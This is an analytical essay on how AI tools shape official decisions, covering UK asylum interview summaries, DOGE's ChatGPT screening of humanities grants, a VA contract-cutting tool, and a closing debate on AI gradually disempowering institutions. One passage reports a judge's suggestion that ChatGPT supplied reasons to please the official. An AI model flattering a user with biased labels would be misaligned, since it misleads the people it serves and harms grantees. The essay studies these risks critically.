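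However, the experiment varied more than where the information appeared. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in keeping with the user's identity, while the user's message only stated that identity ("I am…"). The extra instruction could explain much of the difference, including the remark about centrists. A cleaner test would put identical sentences in both places and, like the financial study, include an irrelevant sentence as a control, because any added text might reorder some rankings.

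The experiment tests whether the models use the fact, since it is one sentence in a short prompt and there is little doubt that they were permitted to read it and that it was retrieved. It does not show that the models discriminated against applicants from any group, because the description applied to the person asking and not to the cases being ranked. An office's list of the records a system reads is incomplete unless it also states how each record enters the prompt.

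### From a changed output to a changed decision

All three studies measure the model's output, not what people did with it. *Reading Is Not Using* explicitly leaves open whether users trust, accept or override the recommendations, and no official acted on the rankings in Neumann and colleagues' scenarios. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that the emergency department comparison tested blinded second opinions and "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient than about the exact diagnosis.

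An AI adviser can retrieve new data reliably and still change few decisions. Suppose an office connects a new database to its AI adviser, and 300 of its next 1,000 cases have a relevant entry. The system has permission to read 270 of these entries, retrieves the right passage in 240 cases, and changes its recommendation in 60. In 30 of those 60, the official has read the entry herself and would have made the recommended decision anyway. She follows the new recommendation in 10 of the other 30. The system retrieves the right passage in 89% of the cases where it has permission, but its access to the database changes only 1% of the office's decisions. If the system made the decisions alone, all 60 changed recommendations would take effect.

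Failures at an early step can also hide problems at a later one. If a model receives only short extracts, as in the US contract reviews discussed below, testing it on those extracts cannot show whether it would have used the missing pages. Giving it the full text might change many recommendations, or the model might still fail to use the added pages.

Studies of tools in use have the opposite limitation. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. This is evidence about real decisions, but comparing care with and without a tool does not show which records contributed to the improvement. To measure that, a hospital could give every nurse the same tool, randomly vary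 whether it reads a particular record, and compare the nurses' final decisions.

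## UK asylum cases: a model that summarises the file but does not decide

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has given its asylum caseworkers two AI tools that supply information but do not recommend a decision. One summarises the applicant's interview, and the other finds and summarises government information about the applicant's country. Ministers say neither tool can decide a claim. Critics say choosing what a caseworker reads can change the result.

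### Where the tools enter a claim

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, describes how the Home Office decides asylum claims. After a short screening interview, an official questions the applicant at length about why they fled. A caseworker, who may not have conducted that interview, then decides the claim in writing. Applicants can usually appeal a refusal to a tribunal.

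The caseworker has to answer two questions. The first is whether the applicant more likely than not has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and fears persecution because of it. This depends largely on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. The second is whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the applicant returns, which depends largely on conditions in the country.

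The Asylum Case Summarisation tool mainly affects the first question. It reads the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, and writes a short summary. The summary includes facts from the applicant's other documents only if they came up in the interview. The Asylum Policy Search tool mainly affects the second question. It answers typed queries using the Home Office's country policy notes and its responses to requests for country information. Caseworkers can still open the full transcript and notes.

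According to Open Rights Group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on GPT-4o, the model also used in the second version of Penda's tool in Kenya. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) instead names the older GPT-4. No published government document names the model, as Illingworth notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

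The search tool reached every decision-making unit by July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible, Norris (2026). All asylum caseworkers now have access to both tools, but they may not use both in every case. In March 2026, Norris said the Home Office was also developing an assistant for writing asylum letters.

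### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had one of two AI tools with others who did not. The Home Office piloted each tool in two decision-making units, and chose the four units because they were available.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
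| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. About 12 of the 37 minutes came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Staff logged their own times, and the Home Office does not report assigning caseworkers to groups at random. Faster or more enthusiastic staff could account for some of the difference.

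In the pilot of the summarisation tool, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The live system does not have this check. The pilot's time savings and quality results therefore come from summaries that had passed the specialists' check, and the 23-minute saving does not account for the time they spent checking.

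Figures on caseworkers' confidence come from small surveys. Of the 26 people who answered the survey on summaries, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said they contained the right amount of information. Critics often quote the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries, who appear to be about six people. For the search tool, 79% of 39 respondents were confident that its answers accurately represented the policy notes, and 5%, or two people, were not.

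### Whether the pilots could detect a change in decisions

To assess decision quality, the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. A decision was "sustained" if it passed the quality check, whether it was a grant or a refusal. The proportion of sustained decisions was similar with and without each tool. The barristers misread this as meaning that similar proportions of cases had reached the same outcome, and criticised it as a measure of quality.

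The result is still weak evidence that the tools did no harm. The Home Office does not give the number of decisions it reviewed or the proportion sustained. Its quality checks were also unreliable. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that senior caseworkers found only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions that they checked satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The proportion was even lower the previous year, which included most of the pilots. Inconsistent marking tends to hide real differences between groups.

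The pilots were also too small to rule out a change in grants and refusals. If half of applicants normally succeed, 334 cases with summaries and 95 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. For the search tool, the figure is about 13 points. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the cases as independent, although each caseworker handled several. In the pilot of summaries, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but that comparison used even fewer cases. The Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test for all groups of applicants.

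### Checks on summaries in live use

After the summarisation tool launched, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first assessment. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group argues that both figures are well above the 9% in the pilot.

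The comparison is unreliable because the criteria changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, according to Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists judge it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score how well it covers the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot make it fail. The live failure rate could therefore include unhelpful summaries that the pilot would have kept, and exclude summaries with serious omissions that the pilot would have removed.

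Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases handled in those months. A random sample of 203 is large enough to estimate a failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there are. The low share matters because caseworkers now have to notice faults themselves, whereas in the pilot a specialist checked every summary before a caseworker saw it.

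### The Home Office's argument

The Home Office argues that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process" because trained caseworkers make every decision and must read all the evidence.

The first premise is true of formal authority. Neither tool grants or refuses a claim, and no published account describes either one recommending an outcome. But AI Consult changed some of the Kenyan clinicians' decisions, and the recommendation changed some of the Kentucky judges' decisions, even though the clinicians and judges also had the final say.

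The second premise describes a rule. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all evidence and case notes specific to the applicant, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted. Such a rule could prevent most of the harm from a bad summary, but nobody has published evidence of how often caseworkers follow it.

The time savings raise doubts about whether caseworkers check the summaries against the full transcripts. The barristers argue that it is hard to see how the tool would save any time if caseworkers had to check every summary this way. Illingworth goes too far in saying that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. A caseworker may return to a transcript weeks after the interview, and a summary could save her a second reading or help her read faster because she already knows what the claim is about.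 Pilot users did describe it as a refresher. But the saving of a third of the time spent on transcripts could also have come from some caseworkers skipping pages, and the evaluation does not distinguish between these explanations.

Caseworkers have reasons to skip pages. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target. If targets rise because a tool saves time, a caseworker who still reads everything may fall behind.

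The tools could influence decisions even if both premises were true. The Home Office reports that none of the pilot users it interviewed felt the summary had influenced their decisions, but it interviewed only 11 people, and a caseworker cannot notice the effect of a fact she never saw. The evaluation also says the summary could not influence decisions because it does not replace any stage of the process. But a summary can have influence without replacing a stage, because reading it before the transcript can affect which passages a caseworker reads closely.

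The reading rule also offers less protection against errors by the search tool. Country notes are not evidence specific to the applicant, though the Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note before deciding. There is no standard operating procedure for using the tool, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Some caseworkers consult it before the interview. If its answer leaves out a risk to a particular religious minority, the interviewer may not ask about that risk. The applicant's account of it may then never enter the transcript, so a caseworker could later read every page and still not find it.

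### The critics' argument

The critics begin by noting that both tools write new text and must leave things out. This is true of any summary, and model-written notes can omit the fact that matters, as in the tests on company reports. During the pilot, the summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who suspected an error had to search for the passage. The barristers assume that the search tool also lacks references, but they are probably wrong, since pilot users said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

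Their next premise is that caseworkers will rely on the summary instead of the source. Automation bias and heavy caseloads make this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A few caseworkers said the tool saved them little time because of the missing references, which may even have led some careful caseworkers back to the transcript.

The critics' argument also requires that some of the omissions affect outcomes. This probably happens occasionally, since asylum decisions depend on details, but neither the legal opinion nor the published summary of the October investigation identifies a claim that failed because of a faulty summary. Such a case would be hard to find because applicants do not see the summaries, and a refusal letter that overlooks a fact looks much the same whether the model or the caseworker missed it.

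Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI, Illingworth reports. Applicants can obtain the transcript and recording of their interview, but not the summary. The Home Office says this is because the summary is only an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. Its case for not telling applicants therefore depends on this review requirement, as does its case that the tools have no influence.

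The barristers conclude that keeping applicants uninformed is likely to be unlawful because fairness gives them a right to know about the tools and see the output. This is a legal opinion for a campaign group, not a court ruling. Even if a court disagreed, there would be a strong practical argument for disclosure, because the applicant is often the person best able to spot a missing fact. Showing them a short summary before the decision would take little effort, but they would need time, and often a translator or lawyer, to check it, which could use up some of the time the tools save.

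Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. It found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not support the idea that the minutes saved in the pilot have produced quicker decisions. They also do not show that the tools slowed decisions. There may have been fewer cases left to decide, since the number awaiting a decision had already fallen by 36% in the year to September 2025, and staff numbers may have changed.

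### A missing detail, with and without the reading rule

In a hypothetical case, a man says at his screening interview that police detained him for two weeks after a protest. In his main interview, he says he spent three days in a police cell. Thirty pages later in the transcript, he explains that officers then kept him under guard in a hospital for the rest of the two weeks. The model's summary mentions the three days in the cell but leaves out the hospital stay.

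A caseworker who relies on the summary sees a contradiction between the two interviews. She puts the chance that his account is true at 45%, below the "more likely than not" standard, and refuses the claim. If she had read the explanation, she would have put it at 60% and gone on to consider the risk he would face on return. The summary changed the decision even though it contains no false statement and makes no recommendation.

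Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims depend on a detail the summary omits, and a caseworker who reads the whole transcript notices it 90% of the time. Without summaries, if every caseworker reads the whole transcript, they miss the detail in 2 of the 20 claims. The influence of the omissions is the number of additional misses once caseworkers have the summaries.

| Arrangement | Caseworkers who read everything | Readers who notice the detail | Claims where they miss it | Decisions changed by the omission |
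|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 100% | 90% | 2 | – |
| Summary, no reading rule | 50% | 90% | 11 | 9 |
| Summary, rule mostly followed | 90% | 90% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Summary, rule always followed but attention drops | 100% | 70% | 6 | 4 |

The rule removes most of the summary's influence if nearly all caseworkers follow it and read as carefully as before. But the summary may make them read less attentively, perhaps because they think they already know the case. It can then change more decisions, even if everyone follows the rule, than it would if only some followed it but read carefully. The audit log that the barristers recommend would record which pages a caseworker opened, so it would detect skipped pages but not inattentive reading.

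These figures include only the harm from omissions. A good summary can also highlight a fact that a tired reader would have missed, and an omission can help an applicant if the missing detail would have damaged their credibility.

### A trial that could measure the influence

The Home Office could measure the summarisation tool's influence by randomly assigning cases to three groups. In the first, caseworkers would have only the transcript, as they did until April 2026. In the second, they would have the transcript and the summary under the current rules. In the third, they would get the summary only after reading the transcript and recording a provisional decision. The model would summarise every interview, but caseworkers would not see the summaries for the first group. A difference between the second and third groups would be an effect of the summary's position in the decision process.

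A live trial would have to be large. If half of applicants succeed without summaries, detecting a fall to 48% would take about 9,800 cases per group, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial, and more after allowing for each caseworker's habits. This is feasible for the department, which had about 62,000 cases awaiting an initial decision in September 2025. But comparing grant rates would miss any effect of the summaries that turned some grants into refusals and as many refusals into grants. Specialists should therefore also reread a sample of files, without knowing which group each case came from, and record any important fact that the decision overlooked.

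An experiment on closed files would be quicker and put no applicant at risk. Researchers would choose files in which one detail supports the applicant's credibility, then give caseworkers the same transcript with a summary that either includes or omits that detail. Because each omission should make refusal more likely, the effects would be less likely to cancel out. If omissions raised refusals from 50% to 60%, about 400 decisions per group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

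Half of the caseworkers in each group could also use software that makes them open every page of the transcript before deciding. If the omission changed decisions only among caseworkers without this requirement, the reading rule would be an adequate safeguard as long as the Home Office enforced it. The experiment should also record how long caseworkers take, because if compulsory reading eliminated the 23-minute saving, much of that saving probably came from skipping pages.

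## US grant and contract cancellations: a model shown only short extracts

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created that January, used AI models to review US humanities grants and veterans' health contracts. In the grant review, DOGE gave the model only a short description of each project, and the officials who used its answers read no more than that. In the contract review, which began the same month as the grant review, DOGE gave the model only the opening pages of each contract. The UK Home Office, by contrast, requires asylum caseworkers to read the whole interview transcript even when they have a summary.

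Court records suggest, as a rough estimate, that the model had less influence on the grant cancellations than its prominent role implies. Both the grant and contract cancellations still look like clear cases of a model with little information and great influence.

### How a grant reached the cancellation list

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museum projects and teaching. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally assess an application before the chairperson decides. The agency very rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades there, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

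In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. McMahon was the federal judge in a lawsuit brought by scholarly associations and by writers who had lost grants.

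NEH staff first rated the open grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable (N/A) for these themes. On March 12, two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or awarded grants before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

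Fox then used ChatGPT to assess the grants that staff had rated N/A. He gave it the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet, without the application or the experts' reviews. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and instructed it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. His prompt did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

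He copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He also marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI, without distinguishing their low ratings from their high ones.

McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh considered whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with the model. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without knowing that a chatbot had written many of the reasons on it. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

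Congress gave authority over these grants to the chairperson, but McMahon concluded that DOGE made the decisions. McDonald had written to Fox, "as you've made clear, it's your decision", and Fox sent out the cancellation notices himself with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The signature still misleads people. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) describes McDonald as the sender of the notices, and *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (First Amendment Encyclopedia, 2026) says he cancelled the grants on information from subordinates.

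McDonald raised specific objections but gave way after Fox told him of "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic. Unlike the superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory, McDonald did not give way because he lacked information.

### Errors from the question and errors from missing text

ChatGPT linked some unlikely projects to DEI, including the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, and a history of how plastics companies persuaded cities to change their building codes. It also linked a whaling museum's plan for a new pavilion to DEI because the pavilion would create an "inclusive and impactful experience".

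The wording of the question explains most of these errors better than missing text does, because almost any project about people or culture relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion if nobody defines those terms. Missing text does not explain most of the errors. The description of the plastics project, for example, is enough for a reader to see what it is about. With the same question, the full application might have produced even more "yes" answers, since a longer document has more passing mentions of communities and access.

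The missing applications would matter more for a stricter question, such as whether a grant would advance a political or social viewpoint associated with DEI. When lawyers showed McDonald one of the grants, he said he had no basis to conclude that it would have, and the application could well be needed to tell. To separate the two sources of error, an analyst could run Fox's prompt on the full applications, then run a prompt with a clear definition on the short descriptions. A model given the full application might still not use it in its judgment.

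McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may instead have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Some answers seem to fit this explanation. The one about plastics ends with the tag "#DEI" after a sentence unrelated to DEI. At about 180 characters, it is also longer than the prompt allowed, and it contains the prohibited phrase "This description", so either the model ignored two instructions or Fox had used an earlier version of the prompt. But the model also answered "no" for several hundred grants, which it would hardly have done if it had only been trying to please him.

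### Counting the grants

The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) lists a court exhibit containing ChatGPT's answers for 1,162 grant descriptions. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The Authors Guild (2026), another plaintiff, says a DOGE official submitted "thousands of grant descriptions" to ChatGPT. This is probably loose wording, because DOGE's final lists covered only about 1,500 grants.

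The 1,162 is lower than the number of cancellations because ChatGPT assessed only the grants that staff had rated N/A. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the 1,057 grants on DOGE's "DEI" list include both ChatGPT's choices and the staff's. DOGE then went through about 400 more grants that neither had flagged and cancelled most of them too.

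McMahon does not give the number of "yes" answers, but the other totals allow an estimate. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel and about 40 survived, for a total of 1,517. Subtracting the 1,162 rated N/A leaves 355 that staff had flagged. If staff flagged 355 of the 1,057 "DEI" grants, ChatGPT flagged the other 702 and must have answered "no" for the remaining 460 of the 1,162.

| Group of grants | Estimated number | Cancelled | Kept |
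|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by staff | 355 | 355 | 0 |
| Rated N/A by staff, "yes" from ChatGPT | 702 | 702 | 0 |
| Rated N/A by staff, "no" from ChatGPT | 460 | 420 | 40 |
| Total | 1,517 | 1,477 | 40 |

This assumes that all the lists cover the same set of grants and that DOGE followed its stated rule of keeping none of the grants marked as DEI. If the 40 surviving grants were among the 1,477, ChatGPT answered "yes" about 742 times and "no" about 420 times, and the pattern is the same.

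### How many cancellations depended on ChatGPT

By this estimate, DOGE cancelled all the N/A grants that got a "yes" from ChatGPT, but also about 91% of those that got a "no". If the grants with a "yes" would otherwise have survived at the same rate as the rest, ChatGPT's answers led to the loss of about 9% of those 702 grants. That is some 60 grants, or roughly 4% of all the cancellations.

The true number could be lower. DOGE let NEH's leaders propose exceptions only for grants that concerned the American Revolution or whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration. The grants that were kept mostly funded archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Even without a "yes" from ChatGPT, a grant for a book about Black or Native American history might have had less than a 9% chance of being kept. On the other hand, a list with a thousand DEI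 labels may have made DOGE more willing to cancel the grants that ChatGPT had not flagged, in which case ChatGPT contributed to those cancellations too.

ChatGPT's answers would have mattered far more under a different rule. Wolfson at first understood that DOGE was looking only for DEI grants. If it had cancelled only the 1,057 grants on that list, ChatGPT's "yes" answers would have accounted for two-thirds of the cancellations, and a "no" would have saved a grant. But on March 31 Fox asked NEH's leaders to pick out N/A grants that did not conflict with the administration's priorities, and said DOGE would cancel the rest. Cancellation became the default, so most of ChatGPT's answers no longer affected the outcome, although the model and its data had not changed.

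Two-thirds is also an upper limit, because Fox could have marked many of the 702 grants himself. He had his keyword list, and he testified that a grant focused on any ethnicity, culture or gender counted as DEI. At two minutes each, he could have read all 1,162 descriptions in about 39 hours, so ChatGPT may have saved him only about a week of work.

### Choosing a grant and giving a reason for it

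Each of ChatGPT's answers classified a grant and gave a reason for the classification. A classification can influence a decision only if it comes first, but a reason can also help an official defend a decision she has already made.

There is good evidence that DOGE had chosen its general target first. On March 12, before staff had sent their ratings, Cavanaugh emailed McDonald a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden, with about $322 million unspent that the government could "presumably" recover. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a "clean slate". Fox said he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which sounds more like seeking a justification than asking an open question.

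ChatGPT's answers were still more than excuses, because DOGE had not decided on every grant by March 12, and a "yes" later made a grant ineligible for rescue. If Fox had saved a dated list of the grants he meant to cancel before he opened ChatGPT, comparing it with the list of 1,057 would show how many he added because of the model.

ChatGPT's reasons did little to justify the cancellations either. The notices to grantees omitted them and instead cited a new direction for NEH's funding and an executive order on cutting activities that the law does not require. McDonald argued for sparing grants because ChatGPT's reasons were weak. In Kentucky, a recommendation may have protected judges from blame, but here the reasons became evidence against the government because hundreds of them showed that the only ground for classifying a project was its connection with a race, sex or other protected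 characteristic.

### The ruling of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint, and the Fifth by selecting grants for cancellation based on race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Congress had also never given DOGE any power over NEH's grants.

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only as an intermediate step. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project." DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had also defended individual classifications under oath. He agreed, for example, that a documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it focused on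 "a singular race".

The ruling settles who was legally responsible, which does not depend on how many outcomes the model changed. An official who adopts a chatbot's discriminatory reason is responsible for it even if she would have cancelled the grant anyway. The government's argument is also weak as a causal explanation, because DOGE cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that ChatGPT had not linked to DEI.

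ChatGPT answered "yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and "no" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon reasonably treats the pair as evidence that ethnicity determined the label. It is weaker evidence about which grants lost funding, because most of those labelled "no" did too.

Without the lawsuit, ChatGPT's role might never have become public. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and presented them as the full record. McMahon then ordered a proper search, which turned up about 3,700 more, including those that described the use of ChatGPT.

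McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and permanently barred it from acting on them. The order covers all the affected grantees but does not require immediate payment, and grantees may have to sue for the money separately in the Court of Federal Claims. The Authors Guild said on the day of the ruling that it could not tell whether NEH would reinstate the grants and pay, because in its view the administration had ignored an earlier order in the same case. Collins reported the next day that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

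### Veterans' contracts and the first 10,000 characters

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 the president gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined DOGE's effort at the VA on March 17 and finished the first version of a contract review tool the next day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged.

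The tool gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica estimated this at about 2,500 words, but in ordinary English it is closer to 1,700. OpenAI already had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department had a contract for.

In its first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In its second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to flag services that the department's own staff could easily provide. In a separate analysis of the prompt, ProPublica found that these two tests mattered most, although experts considered both poorly defined.

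The most striking errors came from the first pass, in which the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of about $37 billion. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The repeated figure suggests a common cause, such as a number in a standard form, but ProPublica does not identify one. A more capable model might have made fewer of these mistakes, but the department did not need a model for this step because USASpending, a public database, already had the correct values.

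Other errors occurred because the tool counted missing information as a reason to cancel. In one case the model marked every detail of a contract as "not found" and still labelled it munchable, because it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A cautious system would have sent such a file to a person.

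Showing the model more of each contract would not have fixed every mistake. The model correctly identified a contract for internet service and flagged it anyway, because internet service is "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. The prompt did not explain what a hospital depends on, which was necessary to judge the contract correctly. The prompt also became harsher as Lavingia revised it. ProPublica found that the only clarifications he added in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough".

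### Flagged contracts and cancelled contracts

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that he gave department staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review.

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". He said the department was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts, and that contracting experts and senior staff checked each one several times before cancelling or reducing it. He also said it would not end services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

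If the process worked as Lavingia described, reviewers had far more information than the model and could have caught errors like the one about ceiling lifts. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. If these limits also applied to his list, which is unclear, reviewers would have had little time or space to correct the tool's errors.

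The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but this does not show how many the department cancelled because of it. Officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts overall but did not say which ones. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the flagged list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The department had therefore cancelled roughly between 1% and 30% of the flagged contracts by the time of ProPublica's report in June 2025.

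The two dozen known matches are weak evidence that Lavingia's tool influenced the cancellations. The department had ended about 0.8% of its contracts, so 2,000 contracts chosen at random would have included about 16 of the cancelled ones. The real number of matches may be far larger, however. DOGE had also begun selecting contracts for cancellation before Lavingia wrote the tool, so some of the matches could have been on an earlier list.

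## Whether position or capability limits AI's influence across society

In the grant and contract reviews, officials gave a model an important role without first testing how well it did the job. Writers on the long-term effects of AI disagree about the opposite case, whether institutions can keep a very capable model in a minor role. If they can, position will limit AI's influence however good the models become, but otherwise more capable models will eventually gain more influence.

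### Institutions as a limit on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep control, and they predict that a growing share of people's work will consist of directing and controlling AI. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) splits intelligence into capability and power. Power in this sense depends on a system's affordances, including its position and data access.

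*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument, whose first premise is that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from an effect on society. Developers turn a method into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the early steps with programming, where language models came first, then code editors built on them, then individuals making simple apps. Each step has its own speed limit, which a better model may not remove. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

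The other premises are that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions can shape AI's effects even if its capabilities advance quickly.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a central point of disagreement. If it happened, capability could grow faster than institutions could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

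Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is convincing about permissions, since a model does not gain the right to approve loans by becoming better at arithmetic. But the reply does not cover the possibility that a bank may give a model that right because it has become better at judging loans. They say that the limits "are (and should be)" external and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it depends on institutions continuing to choose those limits.

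Slow adoption is also weak evidence of how large the eventual effect will be. The essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but predicts that AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

### Many small delegations

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions may give up these limits even if no AI system seeks power and capability never jumps suddenly. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. A government that relies on taxes from its workers, for example, has a reason to educate and represent them.

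If AI replaces that work, both reasons weaken. Strikers have less leverage when their employer can do without them, and people without wages have less to spend. Where a market or a state already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do. The damage can also spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over what happens to them.

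Competition drives institutions to delegate individual tasks to AI. Suppose two lenders use the same model, but only one has staff review each loan. If the model is good enough, the lender without reviews will operate faster and at lower cost, and its competitor may have to drop its reviews too. Each manager makes an ordinary decision about one workflow, without anyone deciding how much influence AI should have over lending as a whole.

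Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. This could raise a system's influence even if its capability and position stay the same, because loan officers' own decisions will probably differ more often from the model's as they lose practice.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also interpret what is happening and react to it. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail, and an expectation of losing control to AI could similarly produce organised opposition. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance.

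That criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in another, as when companies use their new wealth to oppose laws that protect jobs. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't establish how likely that is.

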